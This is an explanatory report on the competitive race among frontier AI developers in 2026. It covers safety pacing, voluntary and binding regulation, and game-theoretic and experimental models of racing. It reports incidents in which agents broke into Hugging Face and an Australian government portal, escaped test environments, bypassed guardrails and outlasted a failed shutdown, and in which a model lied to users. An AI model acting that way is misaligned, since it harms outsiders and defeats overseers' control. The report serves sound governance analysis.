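# Balancing speed and safety in the AI race: how companies, governments and international bodies share the work

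## The AI race and the bodies that try to restrain it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are frontier developers, companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete to release the most capable model first. Checking a new model for dangers takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. Companies, industry groups, auditors, governments and participants in international meetings have tried to keep this competition from crowding out safety work. Their methods range from a company's promise about its own conduct to laws that carry fines.

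### Why being first is worth so much

Customers move quickly to the newest model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the previous quarter. We can't calculate the cost of a late release from this figure, because some customers would have kept paying for an older Claude, but it shows that a model has a short selling life.

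A lead also fades quickly. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited by TechCentral.ie. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, but Anthropic's costs do not fall with it. Since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of sales at its rate in the first half of 2026. A company in that position needs the higher prices that customers pay only for the best model.

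Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks of extra safety work would therefore use up half of a three-month lead.

The advantage may also compound. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, so the company with the best model also has the best research tool. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it completes this loop. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company concedes in the prospectus that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard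 them.

Governments compete as well. In September 2026, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.

### The safety work that takes time

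Before a release, a developer's staff and outside evaluators test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it does things nobody asked it to do. Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. A threshold protects people only if the company finishes the tests before it puts the model to use.

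Securing a model mostly means guarding its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the safeguards around it. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software components with its own, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This work takes staff as well as time. Dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring teams, and the company is moving more than 100 other employees.

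On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, after testers found it adept at lying to users. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the company had to balance the model's persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay partly for that persistence, so reducing unauthorised behaviour can make a model less useful as well as take time.

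Companies can also slow down deliberately through pacing, which means holding back the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up, without stopping development. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. In November the company said it had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make later ones more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The same objection applies to any delay that a company both announces and measures itself.

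### Voluntary, co-regulatory and binding arrangements

Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules, which have no legal force. Pre-release testing in the United Kingdom is also voluntary. For about two years, most major developers have let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examine their new models. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. Critics complained, but the company had broken no law.

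Under co-regulation, the law sets a duty, and industry or a standards body works out how to meet it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks that their models create. A code of practice sets out the detail as commitments that companies can sign to show how they comply. A company that declines to sign must show in some other way that it complies. Technical standards can serve the same purpose. These are specifications adopted by a recognised body, such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) or CEN-CENELEC, its European counterpart.

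A binding arrangement sets both the duty and the penalty in law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that does not comply.

Self-regulatory organisations are hard to classify. They are run by an industry and set and enforce rules for its members, in some sectors under a public regulator's supervision. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken FINRA as the model for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and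 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they intend to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Without that oversight, the authority would be a voluntary arrangement, however strict its rules.

### Who knows, who can compel, and how fast

| Body | Example | What it knows | Whom it can compel | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, Anthropic | Its own models, test results and training plans | Its own staff | Days to weeks |
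| Industry association | Frontier Model Forum | What its members agree to share | Its members, within the terms of membership | Months |
| Standards body | ISO, CEN-CENELEC | The practice on which its expert committees agree | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts the standard | Usually years |
| Auditor | METR | What the developer lets it see | Nobody, though it can publish its findings | Weeks to months |
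| AI safety institute | UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI | Its own test results, and what other parts of government know about threats | Nobody, where testing is voluntary | Weeks for each model |
| National or regional government | Australia, California | What companies report and what its own experts find | Companies that do business in its territory | Months for an order, years for most laws |
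| International forum | Paris call for AI safety and security | What states and companies tell one another | Nobody, unless states turn a pledge into law | Months for a pledge, years for a treaty |

Auditors and safety institutes exist largely to pass knowledge from developers, who hold most of it, to governments, which hold most of the power to compel compliance. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation examines a developer's models or practices and reports its findings. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with continuing, employee-like access to the company, and so sees training as it happens as well as the finished model. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators.

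AI safety institutes are the government bodies that test advanced models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry say CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest systems properly. This claim needs independent confirmation, because the companies planning their own safety body benefit from it. But it does point to a practical limit, since an institute has to hire from the same small pool of specialists as the developers.

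Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its duties on general-purpose models first applied in 2025. A state can sometimes act sooner than a national government or the European Union. On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend stronger safety laws within two months and urged Congress to adopt California's rules as a national minimum. Congress could instead pass a law that displaces (pre-empts) state laws on the same matter.

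Canada, France and four other countries have joined ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the Paris call, an international pledge to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and nobody has yet said how the signatories will enforce the pledge, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

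### What made the question urgent in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself.) The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, published a brief independent investigation in August, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The developer ranks highest for knowledge in the table because it has access to the most information, but it may not have looked at that information.

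Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, grants that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he fears the same conduct in more capable systems. He suggests that within 6 to 12 months, such a group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and he offers no calculation for it. His claim that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, has better support. Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its models breached three organisations during tests with faulty settings, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time.

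Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had got out of test environments, in some cases into live systems. On 20 September an automatic shutdown mechanism failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Fladgate also cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had overstepped acceptable bounds. That total covers everything from bypassed guardrails to escapes, so it is a poor guide to how many incidents were serious.

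Australia learned on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health insurance statistics in June. The government called the company's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November it announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI, with a new regulator and "significant penalties", but it has published neither a draft law nor a start date, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

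Meanwhile, the developers' leaders had changed their public position. On 12 September Amodei called for slower growth in capabilities, with outside evaluators placed in each company as a first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within about nine hours. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) contrasts this support with years of feuds between their companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace. By the end of the month, several of the companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls.

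### The two fears

One fear is that developers will sacrifice safety for speed. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer, TechCentral.ie reports. If so, Anthropic has a commercial reason to relax its precautions, and less careful rivals have less to hold them back. An arrangement that relies on each developer's restraint therefore needs to give developers a reason to keep their precautions even when they are losing customers.

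The other fear is that rules will stop useful innovation and protect the largest firms. Delay also harms people. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of a slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease a few years before medicine could cure it. The concern about large firms came up when Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that frontier developers could agree on safety standards. This would be a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects defined conduct from liability. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition authority, answered that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

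Smaller developers have a similar worry about the planned standards authority, which would decide which models count as frontier models and so need evaluation. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 reports for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that some people in the industry fear the authority would become a barrier to entry, above all for developers of open models. If a badly designed rule makes evaluation expensive but easy to pass, the largest developers will pay for it and carry on as before, while a small competitor may have to leave the market.

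## How competition weakens safety, and what would change the incentive

Developers blame competition for their haste, but the remedy depends on the specific cause. A company may cut safety work because the first to finish takes most of the profit, because it has many rivals, because it can't see what they are doing, or because other people would bear most of the damage. Economists and other researchers have tried to separate these causes with formal models of the race and, more recently, with experiments.

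### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

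A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If the leader's safety level is s, its rival can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. That would earn the rival about s − Δ, the chance that its hurried AI works. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to the rival. The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

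s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the intermediate steps.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster drops to 50%. The risk falls because the rival has less to lose by coming second, while both teams' skill and the technology stay the same.

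The paper's formulas also give the average risk over all possible leads. The table below applies them to μ = 2, where the gap in skill between two teams can be up to twice the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
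| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely in every row. Surprisingly, more information can too. Teams that know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own, all choose the same moderate level of caution, but if they can see that the race is close, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay in front. However, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

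In this model a team loses safety only by skipping precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a further loss that would affect even a company that ran every test. Researchers use current AI systems to do safety research. If development goes twice as fast, a new generation replaces each system in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it. Developers then reach each level of capability knowing less about how to make systems at that level safe.

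### When rivals would slow down together

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). The level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, called the safety threshold, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a race. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk grows or stays level as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

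A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Two firms that both start at the threshold can either pace, advancing at speed g and staying safe, or race. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give an endless race the same value to the firms as it actually has.

The firms race if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. Below this threshold, even two firms that trusted each other completely would choose to race.

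If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own choices. Racing at all times is not an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival always races would do better to slow down for a while. The period of safety is worth more to the firm than the part of its lead it gives up.

Between these two limits, both pacing and racing are equilibria. The distance between the limits is (1 − g)β, where β measures how much a firm's advance reduces its rival's profits. The trust problem therefore exists only because one firm's progress costs the other money.

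One of the paper's examples has an effective hazard of 0.9, which falls in this middle range between the limits of 0.5 and 1. Two level firms would both rather pace, since each is then worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 if they race. But neither wants to slow down first, because a firm with a small lead that does so while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

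Pacing is demanding for a firm that is ahead, because it must wait while the follower develops at full speed. The two advance together only once they are level. If level firms have gone slightly past the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they have gone far past it, they keep racing, because a pause would be long and their existing models would stay dangerous throughout. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to sustain if it starts before capability is far ahead of safety.

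Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks its promise to pace can race unseen during that delay. By the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival can't recover, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. At higher hazards it can survive any delay, and at lower hazards it fails even without one. In practice, delays can last months. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months in 2026, so a rival that watched only its releases would have learned of the model that much later. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who can report on models that a company has not yet released.

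Their result can be reconciled with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models let companies do different things with the information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can use it only to decide how many corners to cut, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch a rival that breaks its word and to respond. Some kinds of transparency are therefore more helpful than others. A public ranking of unreleased models, with no agreement behind it, could make a close race worse. An evaluator who reports only whether each company has kept to an agreed pace gives rivals less reason to hurry.

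Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate the real hazard, so we can't tell from their paper which range the industry is in. Executives disagree about how large the hazard is. One who believes it is small will prefer to race even if every rival offers to stop, and better monitoring won't change that preference.

### The prize and the harm to others

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each of two forces makes labs go faster than they would under a common rule. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. The other is the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, but a lab choosing its speed counts only the added risk to its own.

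The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

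| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the risk it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize, but the externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule, chosen to maximise the labs' joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

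(The figure of 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Gan explains the difference in speed by calculating how much risk an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the threshold is 0.25% a month, which is the labs' discount rate. For a racing lab, it is about 8.3%. The externality accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the increase, because each of three labs counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the contest accounts for the other 7.5.

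The contest's share of the danger depends on whether we remove the contest or the externality first. If we remove the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate the race from the common rule, or 91%. If we remove the externality first, the contest accounts for 39%. The shares differ because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the risk gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. The average over the two orders is 65%. When Gan assumes that a full-speed race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

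The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are judgements from a hypothetical scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend exactly the 50% he had assumed. Anything else that makes companies hurry, such as overconfidence or government pressure, would therefore be included in his measure of the contest. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or if full-speed development carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. The 0.06% should not be read as a target, because it amounts to an almost complete halt. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47%.

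Gan applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed. He concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. It could still reduce the danger. When Gan raises every lab's safety share in the model from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by moving more computing power into capability research. He doesn't claim that the Accord's audits would have an effect that large.

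The risk also rises with the number of labs. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each new lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and every lab then takes into account a smaller share of the total risk. Each new lab in this model also brings its own computing power, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) splits the same total resources among more developers. According to Gan, that paper reaches a similar conclusion, finding that the split moves resources towards speed.

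A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. In Gan's baseline case, its rivals don't respond if it slows down a little, and they slow only part of the way if it slows down a lot. If the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving lab keeps, its rivals would speed up when it slowed down a little.

### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and could then see each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

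In each round, the players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and it could stop at any time after the fifth. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

A winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all its points. The probability was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no setback. This follows the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers who ignore safety move faster, save the cost of precautions and bear the risk of failure themselves.

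Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment: that people would play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The game's scoring may partly explain this. In a nine-round race under the 60% cap, a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries a setback risk of less than 7%. Even under the 90% cap that risk is only 10%, so some Unsafe play was a good bet in every group.

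The researchers also found that a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, this nearly doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe for a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe. The response was sensible because, under the 60% cap, a player facing someone who always chooses Unsafe can expect about 27 points by doing the same and about 5 by always playing Safe.

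Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which is the finding in the paper's title. The evidence for this is weaker than for the response to opponents. The effect of position was only just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Both figures are for players who, like their opponents, had chosen Safe in the previous round. Because the researchers found these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, another team should test them before anyone bases a policy on them. The experiment also provides no evidence about harm to others, since only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback.

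*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In a comprehension test, another, smaller model recalled the rules almost perfectly but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices may therefore not have been strategic, and the different rates are little evidence of how AI agents would behave in a real race. In games with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

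### Whether developers already have reason to be careful

Some people think the models exaggerate the problem. Mark Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown because developers have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, similarly argued that a team needs some safety just to build an AI that works in the real world.

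This is true of harms that customers notice. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after testers found it adept at lying to users, and few businesses would pay for an assistant that deceives them. The argument is less convincing for harms to outsiders. Hugging Face had not bought anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so OpenAI stood to lose less than it would from a fault that drove customers away.

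Fudenberg and Koh make a stronger version of the argument, because the firms in their model slow down purely to protect their own profits when the hazard is high enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a simpler two-player game, where restraint is stable when the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

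Tan himself disagrees, arguing that a bigger catastrophe does not deter a race already under way. Suppose a company expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway. If disaster is equally likely whoever deploys first, and would hurt both companies equally, then the company faces the same expected harm whether it deploys or waits. That leaves the prize as its only consideration, and it must go first to win it. Making disaster more harmful worsens the outcome for everyone without giving either company a reason to wait. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the resulting cases, where companies deploy even though they expect a loss.

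The dispute is over whether a company can lower the risk by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader can, because only the most capable system creates danger and the leader controls it. Tan describes companies that each assume the other will go ahead, so neither can lower the risk by holding back alone. His argument is therefore strongest when two developers are closely matched and neither believes that the other will stop, and weaker for a company with a clear lead.

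Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will fail to slow the race. Several chief executives backed a slowdown after the break-ins in summer 2026, which is modest evidence against his prediction. Most of them only made statements, though, and no outsider can confirm the training delay that Anthropic announced.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that there are two firms and that each can punish the other by racing. With five or more frontier developers, one that cheated could end an agreement that all the others had kept, and they might disagree about whether it had cheated. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also earn profits by the same formula, and Gan's labs are identical. Real developers differ in money, computing power and how much they would lose in a disaster, so a follower may see a pace that suits the leader as a way to keep it behind.

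The assumption of a single winner matters even more. In Gan's model, halving the weight given to arriving early lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to 49%, while doubling that weight raises the chance to 81%. Today's market looks more like a series of small prizes, because leads fade quickly. Recursive self-improvement could change that by making a brief lead permanent. People who expect this have good reason to take the winner-take-all models seriously, while those who don't have reason to discount the most alarming results.

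### Matching the remedy to the problem

A designer can use these results to work out which incentive an arrangement needs to change.

| Question to ask | Problem if the answer is yes | Remedy that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would developers slow down if coming first earned them nothing extra? | The prize | Profit-sharing, or one speed limit for all | The likely winner has the least reason to agree |
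| Could a developer avoid paying for damage to outsiders? | Harm that falls on others | Liability for the company that deploys | A company can't pay more than it owns |
| Could a developer break a promise for months before anyone noticed? | Secrecy | Embedded evaluators and reports on unreleased models | Works only if developers would rather pace than race |
| Would a developer outside the agreement gain by speeding up? | The number of rivals | Rules that cover every frontier developer, or joint projects | Mergers concentrate power |
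| Do the developers that are behind take the most risks? | Fear of falling behind | Shared safety tools and help for those that lag | The evidence comes from one exploratory analysis |
| Would developers still race if they trusted one another? | They think the danger is small, or they ignore the public's losses | A legal limit | Lawmakers need their own evidence of the danger |

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model by Armstrong and colleagues to study one form of profit-sharing, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profit. If rivals receive some of that money, another company's success hurts them less, which has much the same effect as lower enmity. In the earlier example, a fall in enmity from 1 to 0.4 let the leader raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.5. Developers would have to sign before it was obvious who would win.

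Liability avoids Tan's cancellation problem because it falls only on the company that deploys. Tan calculates that, with two players, it must be twice the loss each would suffer, so that the deploying company faces the loss to both. No court could collect that much after a true catastrophe. Tan argues that the threat still works beforehand, because a company that doesn't know how bad a failure might be has to allow for smaller disasters, after which a court could still make it pay.

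Gan examines a more radical option, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance a single shared frontier. In his model, this removes both the contest and the externality, and labs slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication comes with delays, companies would keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read the results. The model also covers only the danger of losing control over AI, not what criminals might do with the published findings.

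Some remedies conflict. In most models of the race, fewer developers would mean less pressure to speed up, but mergers would strengthen the firms that critics accuse of using safety rules to shut out competitors. A speed limit that covers every developer would reduce the reward for getting ahead without cutting the number of companies, though developers that negotiate one among themselves may break competition law.

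The last question in the table is the easiest to overlook. Evaluators, pledges and information-sharing all rely on developers wanting to slow down and being afraid only of doing so alone. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they may prefer to race at a level of danger that the public would never accept. In that case, developers can trust and monitor one another perfectly and still go too fast, and only a body that answers to the public can be expected to set a slower pace.

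## Deciding which body does which job

Public bodies have the power to slow developers down but know less about the models than the developers do, so most arrangements for frontier AI split safety work between several bodies. The split fails when a body gets a job it lacks the knowledge, independence or power to do.

### Seven jobs and five criteria

The first job is to set a risk limit, such as a capability threshold. Somebody then has to write a test that shows whether a model has reached the limit, run it and review the results. The next jobs are to decide whether to release the model, collect reports when something goes wrong, and punish developers that break the rules.

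Five criteria help assign these jobs. A body has knowledge if it can get access to the model and understand what it finds. It has independence if neither its income nor its employees' careers depend on its conclusions. It has power to compel if developers have to obey it. Speed matters because a result that arrives after the next model is released is of little use. Reach is the share of developers the body covers, including foreign companies and makers of open models.

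| Job | What it needs most | A suitable body | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the risk limit | Independence, reach | Legislature or public regulator, with technical advice | The developer sets a limit that it can later relax |
| Write the test method | Knowledge, speed | Expert group that includes developers' staff | Lawmakers fix the method in a statute, where it goes out of date |
| Run the test | Knowledge, independence | The developer first, then an outside tester | The developer chooses, pays and can dismiss the tester |
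| See the results | Independence, speed | Tester and regulator, with a summary for the public | The regulator learns the results after release |
| Decide on release | Independence, power to compel | The developer, with a regulator able to refuse | A committee decides and nobody answers for it |
| Receive incident reports | Independence, reach | An investigator separate from the regulator | Reports go straight to the body that punishes |
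| Punish breaches | Power to compel | Regulator or court | The only penalty is expulsion from a voluntary club |

A public body should set the risk limit because the limit determines how much danger outsiders must accept, which is a political question as well as a technical one. It is less obvious who should handle incident reports. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) takes aviation as a model, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations. Without that separation, he argues, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to use them politically.

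### When developers do every job

Under pure self-regulation, the developer does all seven jobs, though it may invite outsiders to help with some. Its knowledge and speed are advantages, but the people who judge the danger work for a company that loses money if they find too much. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

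Ansari's study, dated 10 September 2026, tries to systematically compare self-regulation with the alternatives. It covers 20 measures for controlling AI models while people are using them, such as identity checks on customers, filters on a model's answers and an off-switch. Ansari asked what part each measure could play under four kinds of governance.

| Who governs | Central measures | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
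|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, by law | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several countries, by agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| The industry itself | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms that host the models | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Self-regulation ranks weakest. Its one central measure is letting outsiders read a model's written reasoning, which companies can agree to do without a law. Twelve other measures are only supporting, because the large companies already use them and a joint promise would not bind anyone else.

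The three blocked measures are technical proofs of which model is running and what it computed, and each needs an independent body to verify it. Ansari defines self-regulation as having no such body, so his definition alone blocks them. An industry association with accredited laboratories would not count as self-regulation and might score better. Two of the three measures also count as irrelevant under national law and on cloud platforms, because no company offers them yet. The definition therefore rules out only one measure that those two arrangements can use.

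The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the 20 measures were for use and agreed exactly with Ansari on five, but nobody repeated the ratings in the table. Ansari judged what was available from four suppliers' documentation in May 2026. His study gives good reasons why promises among willing companies have limited reach, but its counts don't measure how much safer a law would be.

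### An industry body under a public regulator

US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, the brokers' organisation. FINRA drafts rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves or rejects them. FINRA's examiners then inspect the firms, and its hearing panels can fine or suspend those that break the rules. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Industry fees pay for most of this work, so the SEC gets a large inspection staff that it doesn't have to fund.

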